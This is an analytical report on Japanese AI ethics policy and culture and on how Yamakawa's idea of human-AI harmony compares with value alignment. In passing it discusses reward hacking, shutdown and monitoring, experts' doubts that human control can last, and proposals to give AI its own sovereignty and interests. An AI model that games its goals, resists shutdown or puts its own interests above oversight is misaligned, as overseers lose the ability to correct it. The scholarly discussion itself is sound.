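The ninth article was a late addition. The Society had set up its ethics committee in 2014 after its journal printed a cover drawing of a humanoid robot as a maid with a broom, which many people condemned as sexist. According to Wright (2023), *The Development of AI Ethics in Japan*, Arisa Ema, a member who studies science and society, successfully lobbied for the committee. The committee's draft code of June 2016 had ten articles addressed to researchers, and only the article on privacy also mentioned "systems containing AI". According to slides introducing the committee that month, one reason for writing a code was that committee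 members feared somebody outside the field would issue a thoughtless "three laws of AI", and they did not want the subject to become a political or marketing tool.

Yet the ninth article of the final text is rather like a law for AI. In a statement of 28 February 2017, Yutaka Matsuo, who chaired the committee, wrote that the article has a "reflexive nature", because the guidelines apply to what researchers make as well as to the researchers, "much like in the case of Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics" (Matsuo, 2017). The science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov invented these laws for his fictional robots to obey. Matsuo said that the article was meant to start a discussion about what it means to be a member of society and what it would mean for an AI to comply with ethical guidelines. He mentioned that people in the European Union were discussing legal personhood for robots.

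The discussion began at a public meeting in May 2017. According to JSAI's detailed report, Matsuo told the audience that the technology the ninth article addresses did not yet exist. Ema distinguished three subjects that people call AI ethics: the conduct of researchers, the rules and social effects of AI, and "ethical AI", or machines that themselves act morally. JSAI's guidelines are mostly about the first, though the ninth article falls under the third.

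Danit Gal, an invited panellist who led outreach for an ethics initiative at the engineers' association IEEE, questioned the article. She said that people do not fully understand human intelligence, yet they build AI in their own image and expect it to be as accountable as a human. She also asked whether a country that sees AI as a future partner should give it rights as well as obligations, which the guidelines did not seem to address. According to JSAI's summary, another panellist thought AI would need legal personhood. When Gal asked about basic rights, the other panellists replied that an AI partner would deserve freedom of expression, and that an AI member of society would need to be able to communicate with people to fulfil its responsibilities.

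Their answer is better than the article. An AI that must warn society about dangers has to be allowed to speak, so a duty in Article 7 already implies a limited right to do so. Their answer also brings the guidelines closer to the kind of harmony in which each party can object. But they gave it at a panel, and the article grants no such freedom.

Wright instead argues that science-fiction ideas about AI drew attention away from harms already happening. He notes that the final guidelines do not mention sexism, although a sexism scandal had led to them. The two Japanese texts support him. The 2016 draft forbade discrimination on grounds including race, nationality, religion, sex and disability, while the final version contains only a general request that members take care not to discriminate. The committee removed the explicit mention of sex and added an article about machines that did not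 exist, but this does not show that one change led to the other.

The guidelines have no legal force, and the Society hardly enforces them. Matsuo wrote that there was no pressing plan to check whether papers or research projects conform to them. At the May meeting, panellists told a member of the public that the guidelines would not restrict research.

### "In harmony with AI networks"

On 28 July 2017 the Conference toward AI Network Society published the clearest official text to combine the two phrases, its *Draft AI R&D Guidelines for International Discussions*. The Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, which oversees telecommunications, had convened this expert body in October 2016, and several members of the JSAI's ethics committee took part. The body hoped the draft would serve as a basis for talks at the G7 and the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies.

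The first of the draft's five "basic philosophies" is a "human-centered society" in which all human beings enjoy the benefits of "their life in harmony with AI networks", with respect for human dignity and individual autonomy. The draft's goal is a "Wisdom Network Society", defined partly as one where "humans live in harmony with AI networks". The Japanese text uses *kyōsei* where the English has "harmony", and Yamakawa later chose the same word for his programme.

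The word "harmony" leaves open whether people or AI come first, but the sentence puts people first. Harmony with AI networks is the means by which people enjoy the benefits, and all the benefits go to people. These networks are AI systems connected to one another or to other systems. The drafters said that their definition of AI applied mainly to the narrow systems already in use, though they expected it to be able to cover AGI as well. Harmony with such a network is more like living well with roads or electricity than living with a neighbour. Elsewhere the drafters used the same word in an engineering sense, saying that connected AI systems should operate with one another in "appropriately harmonized manners".

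The drafters made controllability one of the draft's nine principles and did not expect harmony to replace control. Under the draft, developers should consider testing systems in a closed environment before release, and should look out for "reward hacking", in which a system formally achieves its assigned goal in a way that defeats the developer's intention. They should also pay attention to whether the system could be effectively monitored, shut down, disconnected from the network or repaired. The draft allows "humans or other trustworthy AI systems" to do these tasks.

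The experts disagreed about whether such control could last. One drafter told Wright that computer scientists in the group argued humans would not be able to control AI in the future, while legal scholars said they must. The group settled on abstract wording and "soft law", guidance that nobody has to follow, so that everyone could agree. The draft repeatedly describes itself as non-regulatory and non-binding, and it exempts research in secure, closed settings such as laboratories. A phrase like "in harmony with AI networks" suits such a compromise because it could describe a future with or without firm human control.

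Two of Wright's interviewees explained the odd term "AI network society" differently. One, a member of the Conference, thought it came from a Japanese way of thinking in which humans and AI depend on each other. The other attributed it to a struggle between three ministries over who should "own" AI. AI described as an industry would belong to the economy ministry, and AI described as a technology would belong to the education and science ministry, so the communications ministry stressed networks. The rivalry explains "networks" well, but not why the drafters wrote that people would live in harmony with those networks.

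In slides for a United Nations forum on the information society in March 2018, Tsuchiya (2018) shortened the first philosophy to "Achieve a human-centered society", leaving out harmony. The slides also shortened the other four philosophies, so the omission need not reflect a change of policy, but it suggests that human-centredness was the main message.

### AI as a tool

In 2018 the work moved to the Cabinet Office, which set up a new council with some of the same members. The council published the Social Principles of Human-Centric AI in March 2019, and the government adopted them in its national AI strategy that June. They remain the reference point for later guidance but are not legally binding. An entry in the OECD's catalogue of national policies, *Social Principles of Human-centric AI* (2025), describes them as what each stakeholder "should keep in mind".

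The principles rest on three values: human dignity, diversity and inclusion, and sustainability. In the dignity passage of a Japanese version published by Japan's Cabinet Office, the council rejects a society in which people depend too heavily on AI or someone uses it to control people's behaviour. It wants people to master AI "as a tool" (道具), so that they can use more of their abilities, be more creative and do more rewarding work. Illich had the same worry about tools that leave people unable to manage without them, and the passage is closest to the sense of *kyōsei* as conviviality.

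The council left no obvious room for an AI that might join society. It declined to distinguish AI from other software, and discussed the effects of what Japan's Cabinet Office, in Japanese, calls "highly complex information systems in general". Wright points out that the ministry's guidelines had already dropped the JSAI's idea that AI itself should follow the principles. Gal (2019) reached a similar view in *Perspectives and Approaches in AI Ethics*, where she placed China, Japan and South Korea on a range from AI as a tool to AI as a partner. She found that Japan's social principles were moving towards the tool end, while its society "actively seeks and creates partner-like AI and robots".

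The Social Principles do share one ambition with the Whole Brain Architecture Initiative, even though the council and the Initiative don't agree on what AI is. The council wanted people to use AI as a public good for humanity, and the Initiative's mission is to make human-friendly AGI a public good.

Human-centredness still required people to adapt. The council called for an "AI-Ready Society", which it described as "a society adapted to the use of AI", with changes to education, industry, government and working life. Wright criticises this as putting technology first and making society fit it. As his criticism shows, the word "human-centric" identifies the intended beneficiaries but not how much they must adjust. In this respect the official programme required more of people than did the Initiative's vision, in which AI had to harmonise with humanity.

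A member of the council that drafted the principles told Wright that they reflected no specifically Japanese values. The member said the council had compared and combined existing international principles, considering what both the United States and China could accept. The council did debate one "uniquely Japanese" principle, a ban on military AI modelled on the clause of Japan's constitution that renounces war, but dropped it because it would have made international agreement harder.

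In its 2019 AI Utilization Guidelines, Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications wrote that the OECD's recommendation on AI was consistent with the Social Principles and the earlier drafts because Japanese experts had presented them to the OECD's expert group.

### Companies, robots and the law of 2025

The Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications traces the current AI Guidelines for Business to the Social Principles and to "Society 5.0", the government's name for a human-centric society that merges digital and physical systems to produce economic growth and solve social problems. When the guidelines were still a draft, PYMNTS's *Japan Tells Domestic Tech Sector to Prioritize 'Human-Centric' AI Growth* reported that their ten principles included being "focused on human beings" and respecting the dignity of individuals. Companies were also not to build or supply AI to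 wrongfully manipulate people's decisions. The guidelines are voluntary and place duties on businesses, not on the AI.

The language of living together is stronger in research policy. In 2019 the government launched the Moonshot programme, which funds research towards ambitious long-term goals and had a budget of 100 billion yen (about $700 million). Goal 3 is to create, by 2050, robots that learn and act by themselves and live in *kyōsei* with people. The official English version uses "act alongside" human beings, which is weaker because it doesn't imply that people and robots depend on each other. The goal directs research money and gives robots no legal standing. Goal 1 of the same programme is centred on people. It aims to free them from the "limitations of body, brain, space, and time" through remote-controlled robots and other "cybernetic avatars".

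The AI Promotion Act is the only statute among these texts. Parliament passed it in May 2025, and it took full effect that September. According to *Japan's Agile AI Governance in Action*, from the American policy institute CSIS, the Act is meant to encourage work on AI and its adoption rather than limit them. CSIS traces the Act's four basic principles to AI's importance for the economy and national security. The Act sets no penalties for companies that develop or use AI badly. It is mainly concerned with the country's capacity to develop and use AI, rather than with human-centredness or harmony.

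The Act provides for a national AI Basic Plan, and the Cabinet adopted the first one in December 2025. One of the plan's four policy headings is 「AIと協働する」, "working together with AI". *Kyōdō* (協働) is the ordinary word for people cooperating on a task, so the heading treats AI as a colleague. But the policies under it are about how jobs, education and institutions should adapt, and they do not treat AI as having interests to consider. The plan guides government action but does not bind private developers.

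### How far the idea extends beyond Yamakawa's circle

Institutions outside the government also combine the two vocabularies. On its *Mission & Philosophy* page, Tohoku University's language AI centre gives its mission in Japanese as a human-centred society that coexists with AI. The page uses both *kyōson* (existing side by side) and *kyōsei* (living together) for this relation, apparently without distinguishing them. It then lists the seven Social Principles and explains AI alignment as matching AI's abilities to the purposes people intend and its behaviour to human ethical principles. The content is conventional human-centred policy, although the page's phrase "AI-society symbiosis", read on its own, might suggest something like Yamakawa's manifesto.

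The idea that AI could be a member of society with duties of its own has narrower support, some of it from Yamakawa's circle. Matsuo, who defended the ninth article, was a vice-chair of the Whole Brain Architecture Initiative, as Yamakawa told the Future of Life Institute in 2017. Yamakawa sat on the panel that discussed the article that May, and the committee behind the article included Satoshi Hase, the science-fiction writer who later joined the Initiative's discussion of the singularity. These ties show that Yamakawa's circle worked inside Japan's main professional society for AI rather than as a fringe group outside it. They are not evidence that the Initiative wrote the article, and Matsuo credited the revision to public comments, ethics specialists and the Society's editorial committee, among others.

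Discussion of the subject has continued at the JSAI, where a special interest group held the panel *The Need to Study Emergent Machine Ethics Now* in 2025, with Yamakawa, Ichise and colleagues. Emergent Machine Ethics is the study of how norms that favour symbiosis could arise through interaction between humans and AIs, and how people could encourage those norms. Under the ninth article, an AI gains a place in society by following rules that human researchers wrote for themselves. Yamakawa's later programme goes further, because the AI would also help to make the rules.

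## Whether Japanese culture explains the idea

Yamakawa and his supporters sometimes explain the idea of AI as a companion by pointing to Japan's religious traditions and its friendly fictional robots. This could mean that Japanese culture gave rise to the idea, makes it popular in Japan, or gives people a reason to accept it. Each claim needs its own evidence, since a tradition can inspire an idea that few people like, and a popular idea can be wrong.

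### The argument from animism

Animism is the belief that spirits live in things such as trees, rocks and rivers. In Shinto, Japan's native religion, these spirits or gods are the *kami*. The cultural argument gets from *kami* to AI in three steps:

1. *Kami* may dwell in all things, including things that people have made, so the line between living beings and artefacts is faint.
2. Japanese stories therefore show machines living among people. Astro Boy, the hero of a comic that began in 1951, is a robot with human emotions who fights crime. Doraemon is a robot cat who lives with an ordinary family.
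3. People who grew up with these beliefs and stories are readier than Westerners to accept AI as a companion.

Yamakawa gave a cautious version of the cultural explanation in his 2017 interview, when the Future of Life Institute asked him about the common observation that Japan seems more welcoming of automation than the West. He replied that "we are all human" and that one should start by assuming people have more in common than not. He then mentioned *kami*, the unclear boundary between people, other living things and robots, and the two cartoon robots. He added that Tokyo's many foreign restaurants might be another sign that Japanese culture accepts diversity, so he was probably not offering a worked-out theory.

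That caution was gone by June 2025, when the backers of the Intelligence Symbiosis Manifesto announced it. They wrote that the project drew on a Japanese tradition of welcoming robots and other non-human beings as companions. They contrasted this tradition with a Western debate about "guardrails" and alignment, and called the Japanese contribution globally distinctive. According to NDTV's *Make the Robot Your Colleague Not Overlord*, an opinion column, Yamakawa told *Nikkei Asia* that cultural differences make people in Asia more likely to see machines as peers, contrasting Astro Boy and Doraemon with the American Terminator.

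*'Rinri'* (2006), by Naho Kitano of Waseda University in Tokyo, had already worked out the argument in more detail. Some of her evidence comes from customs. Owners in pre-modern Japan often marked a tool with their name and the date they first used it, which was when the tool was believed to acquire a spirit. People still take worn-out tools to a temple or shrine for a ritual burning, and some drivers take their cars to a shrine at New Year to pray for safety. In December 2005 the robot company Tmsuk took its humanoid robot Kiyomori to the Munakata Taisha shrine to pray for robot safety and the success of the industry.

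Kitano then turns to ethics, in Japanese *rinri*, which literally means a reasonable way of forming order and keeping human relationships harmonious. She draws on the philosopher Tetsurō Watsuji, who noted that *ningen*, "human being", combines the characters for "person" and "between". For Watsuji, ethics concerns the relationships between people as much as the people themselves. Kitano extends this to the relationship between an owner and a robot. If the owner treats the robot properly, the robot should respect the owner and act in harmony with them.

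Her argument doesn't lead to Yamakawa's programme, however. In her account, a robot's spirit is tied to its owner, and the robot has an identity only while the owner uses it. She warns readers not to confuse this with the robot of Western science fiction, which has its own mind and point of view. Someone with the beliefs Kitano describes could feel close to a robot for years without thinking it had any aims. Yamakawa's mutual alignment requires much more, because the AI must have its own sovereignty.

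The idea of harmony as deference also returns in *rinri*. Kitano writes that people who overstep their position are condemned and feel shame. Her example is a young Japanese backpacker who entered Iraq against his government's advice, was taken hostage, and was later found dead there. His parents publicly apologised for the trouble he had caused. A robot that fitted into this kind of order would rank below its owner and behave accordingly.

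Kitano does not present Japan as a uniform tradition. She says she uses "the West" only as a mirror in which to see Japan. People who repeat the argument often leave out this qualification.

### Whether Japanese people are fonder of robots

If the third step is correct, people in Japan should view robots more favourably than people elsewhere do. Writers have called Japan the "Robot Kingdom" since the 1980s, but as Sabanovic (2014) points out, cross-cultural research challenges the assumption that the Japanese public is uniquely accepting of robots. The earlier studies date from the years of Sony's robot dog Aibo, long before today's conversational chatbots, so they are better evidence about the old stereotype than about attitudes to AI today.

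*A cross-cultural study on attitudes towards robots* (Bartneck, Nomura and colleagues, 2005) surveyed 53 Japanese people, 24 Dutch people and 19 Chinese people living in the Netherlands, most of them university students. On a scale from 1 to 5, participants rated 14 statements about interacting with robots, the influence of robots on society, and robots that have emotions. The Japanese were more worried than the others about robots' influence on society, although the researchers had expected them to be especially positive. Nationality made no significant difference to answers on the other two topics. The groups were small, and students in one or two places don't represent a country well.

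A larger survey used the same questionnaire. Bartneck, Suzuki and colleagues (2007), in *The influence of people's culture and prior experiences with Aibo*, gathered answers from 467 people in seven countries, 135 of them Japanese. They recruited about half through universities and the rest through online communities of Aibo enthusiasts. Higher scores mean more negative attitudes:

| Topic | Japan | United States | Japan's position among the seven countries |
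|---|---|---|---|
| Interacting with robots | 1.75 | 1.49 | third least negative |
| Robots' influence on society | 2.63 | 2.32 | third least negative |
| Robots with emotions | 2.84 | 2.77 | most negative |

The researchers concluded that the Japanese were concerned about robots' impact on society and particularly about the emotional side of dealing with them. Their averages support only the second part, and only weakly. Japanese respondents were less worried about robots' impact on society than those in four of the other six countries. On the emotional side, they differed significantly only from German respondents, and that difference was barely significant.

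Another problem with the paper is that its separate averages for Aibo enthusiasts and everyone else do not match its national averages. Weighting the two Japanese groups by size gives a score of about 3.2 for influence on society, not 2.63. The national averages also depend on the share of enthusiasts in each sample, which was 60 per cent in Japan but only 38 per cent in Germany. The survey is still decent evidence against the idea that the Japanese stand far apart from everyone else, but it does not reliably show that they are unusually worried.

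Another weakness of questionnaires is that people may give the answer they think others expect. MacDorman, Vasudevan and Ho (2008), in *Does Japan really have robot mania?*, therefore added a test that does not ask for opinions. They recruited academic staff by email, 237 at Osaka University and 479 at Indiana University. Participants used two keys to sort pictures of robots and humans, mixed with pleasant and unpleasant words. If someone sorts faster when humans and pleasant words share a key, they associate the two more strongly. A second version replaced the words with pictures of weapons and harmless objects.

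Men made up 95 per cent of the Japanese sample but only about half of the American one, so the fairest comparison is between men:

| Measure, men only | Osaka | Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| Prefers robots to people (−3 to +3) | −1.76 | −2.23 |
| Feels warm towards robots (−5 to +5) | 0.94 | 0.42 |
| Feels warm towards people (−5 to +5) | 1.22 | 1.23 |
| Feels robots are safe (−5 to +5) | 0.02 | −0.51 |
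| Sorting test: robots with pleasant words | −0.40 | −0.40 |
| Sorting test: robots with weapons | 0.15 | 0.23 |

In the sorting tests, Japanese and American participants associated pleasant words more with humans than with robots, and to the same degree. Both groups associated weapons more with robots, the Americans somewhat more strongly. In the questionnaire, the Japanese were a little warmer towards robots but still clearly preferred people, despite having had far more contact with robots. On an index that counted things like reading about robots, attending robot shows and building robots, Japanese men averaged 11.8 and American men 7.0.

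MacDorman and colleagues acknowledge that the sorting test does not reveal what people really believe. It can pick up associations that someone has absorbed from films or the news and would reject on reflection. The word "robot" was also ambiguous. Participants who knew nothing about robots felt warmer towards them than participants who were familiar with them (1.53 against 0.45), perhaps because the first group was imagining fictional characters rather than laboratory machines. If so, popular cartoons could raise a country's scores without making people there more willing to live with a real robot.

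*A Cross-Cultural Comparison on Implicit and Explicit Attitudes Towards Artificial Agents* (Diana, Kawahara and colleagues, 2022) found a similar split in two experiments with 669 people in Japan and the Netherlands. The Japanese were more positive about robots than the Dutch in questionnaires, but a sorting test showed no difference. In 2005, the Dutch had been the less worried group. Attitudes may have changed since then, or the small early samples may have been unrepresentative. The questionnaires and the sorting test may have given different results because Japanese respondents were living up to their country's image as a robot-friendly place, or because they hold a considered opinion that a test of quick reactions cannot detect.

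The largest difference comes from an Ipsos poll cited by NDTV, in which 25 per cent of Japanese respondents said that products using AI make them nervous, compared with 64 per cent of Americans. Japan's share was the lowest of any country. The NDTV column dates the poll only to "last June", which could mean 2024 or 2025. The 39-point gap shows that Yamakawa's audience at home is calmer about AI than an American one. But people may be calm because they regard AI as a household appliance, or because they rarely think about it. The question was not about whether they would accept AI as a peer.

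Some people in Japan treat robots as companions. In a master's thesis based on fieldwork, Gray (2026) describes a grassroots initiative called Robot Friendly, whose members take their robots out in public as family members. Gray interviewed the initiative's ambassadors, company heads and robotics researchers, who are among the people most likely to be enthusiastic. NDTV reported that the manifesto had dozens of signatories soon after its launch, including influential safety researchers overseas. That is too few to show that the idea is popular in Japan, and the overseas signatories show that people can find it attractive without a Japanese upbringing.

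None of these surveys covered superintelligence or giving AI a say in decisions. They also measured people's stated views and associations, which may differ from how people would treat an AI system if cooperating with it required a sacrifice.

### Whether an old tradition produced the idea

Scholars call the attitude that the cultural argument describes "techno-animism". Kureha (2021), in *日本人とロボット* ("The Japanese and robots"), defines it as recognising a soul in artefacts and trying to establish an affinity with them. The American anthropologist Anne Allison made the term well known in 2006, but the Japanese anthropologist Takuji Okuno had used it in 1983.

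The anthropologist Fabio Gygi, in *Robot Companions*, calls techno-animism "a belief about belief", meaning that it describes what observers think Japanese people believe. He criticizes a 2010 article by Jennifer Robertson, an anthropologist whose work on robots in Japan he otherwise admires, which says that robots are "living things within the Shinto universe". Gygi objects that this assumes an unbroken belief going back to antiquity, when historians know very little about early Shinto. The historian Toshio Kuroda called the idea of an original, purely Japanese Shinto a "ghost image". Inken Prohl, who studies Japanese religion, thinks it highly improbable that the ancient Japanese had a belief system one could usefully call animistic. Gygi traces the picture of Shinto as an egalitarian religion of nature to a group of Japanese intellectuals who wrote between the 1970s and the 1990s.

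This is a strong objection to the claim that the tradition is ancient, but a recent belief can still influence people. Yamakawa was a student in the 1980s, when those intellectuals were writing, and could have absorbed a recent idea as easily as an old one. Showing that *kami* shaped his thinking, though, would require evidence that people who work with robots take *kami* seriously.

The available evidence is limited, but it weighs against the cultural explanation. MacDorman and colleagues report that Japanese robotics researchers often mentioned Shinto animism as a reason for Japan's acceptance of robots, but that none of them admitted to believing in it. Many factories held consecration ceremonies for new robots in the early 1980s, but stopped when robots became common. Scholars have cited a robot priest at a cemetery in Yokohama as a sign of Japan's blurred boundaries. Gygi points out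 that the robot was Buddhist, not Shinto, and that its makers gave a journalist more practical reasons for it: it never forgot an anniversary, and the service was free.

Gygi thinks objects come to seem alive through particular encounters, especially when they do something unexpected. The anthropologist Akinori Kubo watched an Aibo at an owners' meeting walk up to a paper screen, look around and push its head through it. The owner saw a mischievous personality, where an engineer would have blamed a sensor. The owners Kubo studied did not think their Aibos had life in the ordinary sense. Drivers in Europe react similarly when a car breaks down at a bad moment and they feel it did so on purpose. If machines come to seem alive this way, people anywhere could come to see an AI as a companion, and Shinto is not needed to explain it.

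Supporters of the cultural argument also disagree about which tradition is responsible. Robertson credits Shinto. Bartneck and colleagues mention a hypothesis about Confucianism, then attribute the belief in spirits in every object to Buddhism. MacDorman and colleagues add the neo-Confucian idea that mind and matter are one. Scholars who offer this many causes for a special fondness that is hard to find in surveys have probably taken the fondness for granted, although several traditions could have contributed to it.

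A more modest cultural explanation is that Japan's religions gave people less reason to object to human-like machines. MacDorman and colleagues note that Judaism, Christianity and Islam forbid idols, and that a builder of artificial humans might seem to usurp God's role. The Japanese robotics pioneer Makoto Nishimura saw no such problem in 1928, when he reasoned that if humans are the children of nature, artificial humans are "nature's grandchildren". This explanation does not require anyone to believe in spirits or love robots, and it fits the survey results better. However, it explains only why an idea like Yamakawa's might meet less resistance, not why he had it.

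Economics explains much of the rest. Japanese companies that brought in robots usually retrained their workers, so automation did not look like a threat to jobs. American companies more often dismissed workers when they automated. By 2000 Japan had ten times as many industrial robots per person as the United States. It also trained many engineers, and its government hoped robots would help care for an ageing population.

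#### The robot-friendly nation

Government and industry have also had reasons to promote the cultural explanation. Kitano opens her paper with the economy ministry's estimate that the robot industry could be worth 6.2 trillion yen by 2025. She cites a 1985 book published by the carmaker Mazda for the idea that tools have spirits. The anthropologist Hirofumi Katsuno, whom Gygi quotes, describes humanoid robots as an "invented tradition" that government and business use to present Japan as the home of future robotics.

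Critics who call the contrast between East and West a stereotype have a good case. Gygi notes that in the 1980s foreign commentators used the industrial robot as a metaphor for the Japanese, portraying them as rule-bound and mechanical. Thirty years later, commentators portrayed the same people as friendly animists who make no distinction between humans and machines. The contrast between Astro Boy and the Terminator is also selective, because the American films *Short Circuit* and *Bicentennial Man* have robot heroes, and Japanese comics have evil robots as well as good ones. But Japanese scholars, companies and officials have also helped to spread the image of Japan as friendly to robots, and Yamakawa's circle now uses it to win attention abroad.

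Gygi thinks the image has political consequences too. Robertson had argued that Japanese engineers design robots for a Japanese setting, so people think of robots as Japanese. Gygi infers that giving citizenship to a familiar robot can then seem easier than giving it to an unfamiliar foreigner. He connects this with the policy of Prime Minister Shinzo Abe, who pledged 2.39 billion yen (about $21 million) for nursing-care robots. If the robots succeeded, Japan would no longer need the mostly Filipino nurses who care for many of its old people. The budget does not prove that the government meant to keep foreigners out, since a country short of carers could want both robots and immigrants. Still, a society could pride itself on living in harmony with machines while excluding foreigners.

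Culture played a smaller part in Yamakawa's own thinking than the manifesto's announcement suggests. Neither his case for human-like AI nor his later doubts about control depended on *kami*. In 2017 he also argued that a world with many combinations of humans and AI has a better chance of surviving than a uniform one, because technology changes society faster and faster and nobody can know in advance which ways of living will survive. He brought Japanese culture into this argument only to say that Japan's habit of absorbing foreign culture would make such a future easier to accept.

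Culture also cannot explain why Yamakawa reached this view when most of his colleagues did not. The officials and scholars who wrote Japan's human-centric principles grew up with the same shrines and cartoons, yet they called AI a tool. Japanese culture probably gave Yamakawa some of his vocabulary, including the double meaning of *kyōsei*, and stories that his audience would recognise, but this falls well short of explaining the idea.

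### Whether the culture is a reason to accept it

Even if an ancient belief in *kami* had led directly to the manifesto, that would not make the manifesto right. Whether an AI has interests that deserve protection depends on what the AI is like, and whether symbiosis would be safe depends on what the AI would do. A person's feeling that there is a spirit in the machine settles neither question. An idea with a dubious history may still be correct, so Gygi's criticism of techno-animism does not refute Yamakawa's worry that control will fail.

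The manifesto is also addressed to all of humanity, and someone in Brazil or Kenya who has never visited a shrine needs a reason that does not depend on Shinto. Yamakawa's arguments from diversity and from the limits of control offer such reasons, whatever their merits, but his appeal to Japanese tradition does not.

Kureha compares techno-animism with "eco-nationalism", the belief that the world could solve its environmental problems by adopting the traditions and values of one's own nation. Some Japanese writers made this claim about Japan, citing its supposed harmony with nature. Historians rejected these writers' account of the past, and environmental ethicists criticised eco-nationalism itself. The comparison is a fair warning that a country could praise its harmony with AI without having solved any problem of AI safety, just as it can praise its harmony with nature while polluting its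 rivers.

Yamakawa himself has described the same culture as a handicap. In an online comment on why Japan tends to be passive in discussions of existential risk, he listed polytheism and AI-friendly anime among the causes. He wrote that they encourage people to see AI as a cooperative partner and so to underestimate the danger. He also blamed *sontaku*, the habit of guessing what superiors want and keeping quiet about anything that might displease them.

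His comment offers a less flattering explanation of the Ipsos figure. If only a quarter of Japanese respondents are nervous about AI because their culture leads them to underestimate it, the low figure is a reason for concern. An argument for symbiosis that cites these traits because they make people welcoming must also take into account the complacency they cause. Yamakawa's manifesto does warn of catastrophic risks, so he is asking his Japanese readers to worry more than their culture, as he describes it, inclines them to.

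Culture could still affect whether symbiosis is practicable. People would have to accept limits on their own behaviour for an AI's sake, and a public used to treating machines with courtesy might find this easier. Two of Gygi's examples make this doubtful. At a public event, an android called ASUNA looked steadily at a disabled visitor, who was moved to tears. People usually looked away from the visitor or seemed to stare, but the visitor knew that the android had no hidden thoughts or judgements. A Japanese friend of Gygi's felt "healed" by small robots that kept falling over in a dance show. He found them cuter than children or animals because they had no ego and wanted nothing from him. Both people were comforted because the machines had no inner life. An AI that had its own aims and could object to how people treated it would not offer that comfort, and Japanese people would have to learn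 to live with it much as everyone else would.

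## How harmony differs from value alignment

Yamakawa did not originally see harmony as an alternative to value alignment. In 2017 he told the Future of Life Institute that giving a brain-like AI human-like values, so that an AI looking after children would understand how a child feels, seemed "equivalent to the value alignment discussed by FLI and others". He and his colleagues now present symbiosis as a rival to the usual methods of alignment. Researchers use "alignment" for quite different demands on a machine, so whether symbiosis conflicts with it depends on which demand they mean.

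### Asilomar, Russell and Gabriel

The Asilomar principles of 2017 include a short statement of value alignment. According to principle 10, developers should design highly autonomous AI systems so that people can be sure the systems' goals and behaviour will agree with human values for as long as the systems run. Principle 11 lists dignity, rights, freedoms and cultural diversity among those values. Under principle 16, humans should choose whether and how to hand decisions to AI. The drafters wanted both alignment and human control, but they did not explain what to do when people's values conflict.

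Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, gave a more exact account in his book *Human Compatible* (2019). He thinks it is a mistake to give a machine a fixed objective, because people are bad at stating everything they care about and a capable machine will pursue the objective as stated. The machine he proposes has a single aim, to satisfy human preferences, but it starts out uncertain about what they are and learns about them from what people do. Russell uses "preferences" to mean everything a person cares about in how the future might go.

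Russell and three colleagues had put this idea into mathematics in 2016, in what researchers now call an assistance game. A human and a robot receive the same reward:

*R*(*s*, *a*ₕ, *a*ᵣ; θ)

The reward depends on the situation (*s*), the human's action (*a*ₕ), the robot's action (*a*ᵣ) and the human's preferences (θ). Only the human knows θ. The robot starts with a probability for each possible θ and revises these probabilities as it watches the human act.

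Uncertainty also gives the robot a reason to let people switch it off. Suppose it has a plan whose value to its owner is *U*, and it does not know *U*. If it acts at once, the result is worth E[*U*], the average over the possibilities. If it switches itself off, the result is worth 0. It can also describe the plan and wait. An owner who knows *U* will then allow the plan if *U* is positive and switch the robot off if it is not. On average, waiting is never worse than either alternative:

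E[max(*U*, 0)] ≥ max(E[*U*], 0)

If the plan is equally likely to be worth +10 or −6, acting at once is worth 2 on average and waiting is worth 5, because the owner blocks the plan if it is bad. Waiting has no advantage if the robot is already sure of *U*, and its advantage shrinks if the owner makes mistakes. With these numbers, the robot would do better to act at once if the owner judged wrongly more than three times in eight.

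In this model, the robot's objective and uncertainty lead it to defer without being forced. The human may act differently to teach the robot, but the human's values, represented by θ, stay fixed. The model also leaves out the robot's own interests. Russell wants machines to be purely altruistic and to give no weight to their own well-being or survival.

Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, asked in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020) what exactly an AI should be aligned to. He listed six possibilities. They can lead to different behaviour even in a small matter, such as when a smoker with a young child tells an AI to order "the usual":

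1. Instructions: the AI does what the person tells it to do. Taken literally, "the usual" might get the smoker nothing, since no product has that name.
2. Expressed intentions: it does what the person means, and orders the usual brand of cigarettes.
3. Revealed preferences: it does what the person's behaviour shows they prefer. After seeing the smoker finish a packet a day, it might order more without waiting for a request.
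4. Informed preferences: it does what the person would want if they were rational and well informed, which might mean ordering nicotine patches.
5. Interests: it does what is objectively best for the person. It might refuse to order cigarettes even if the smoker would never agree with the refusal.
6. Values: it does what it morally ought to do, as the person or society defines this. It would also consider the child who breathes the smoke.

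The first five concern the person the AI serves, and other people matter only if that person cares about them or benefits from them. Gabriel preferred to align AI with moral principles, but he doubted that anyone could find the true ones and persuade everyone to accept them. So he looked for principles that people with different beliefs could all accept as fair. Human rights are one candidate, because many moral traditions already support them.

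### Moving away from individual preferences

Some later accounts of alignment depend even less on what one person wants. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Tan Zhi-Xuan, Micah Carroll and colleagues argue that preferences represent human values poorly, because a preference leaves out the reasons behind it and a person may have no settled way to rank, say, a career against a friendship. They propose aligning each AI with norms suited to its social role and negotiated by everyone with a stake in that role. A medical AI would then follow the norms of good medicine, even if a patient with a cold demanded antibiotics.

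Gabriel has moved in a similar direction. In *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024), he and his colleagues describe alignment as a four-way relationship between the assistant, its user, its developer and society. An assistant is misaligned if it favours one of them at the disproportionate expense of another. For example, a shopping assistant would be misaligned if it steered its user towards the developer's own overpriced goods, or if it helped its user defraud strangers. In 2025, Gabriel and Geoff Keeling argued that the principles for AI should come from fair processes, and that developers must be able to justify those principles to the people whom an AI's actions affect.

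These revisions answer part of the argument for harmony, because their standard for judging an AI is also how several parties fare together. But Gabriel and colleagues protect only the human parties. They count it as misalignment when an assistant pursues its own goals in ways that harm people, but they list no form of misalignment in which people sacrifice the assistant.

### Comparing them point by point

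The table compares harmony with two accounts of alignment. Harmony in the working sense is a relation in which humans and AI stay different, adjust to each other, are not made worse off by the relation, and can object.

| Question | Russell's machine | Gabriel's four-party account | Harmony |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is aligned or harmonious? | The machine | The assistant, judged by how it treats three other parties | The relation between people and AI |
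| Who adapts? | The machine, while people may help to teach it | Mainly the assistant | Both sides |
| Whose values count? | Those of all humans | Those of users, developers and society | Those of humans, and of the AI if it has any |
| Do the AI's interests count? | No | No | Yes, if it has interests |
| What counts as failure? | The machine acts on a wrong idea of what people prefer | One party gains at the disproportionate expense of another | One side loses, is absorbed by the other or cannot object |

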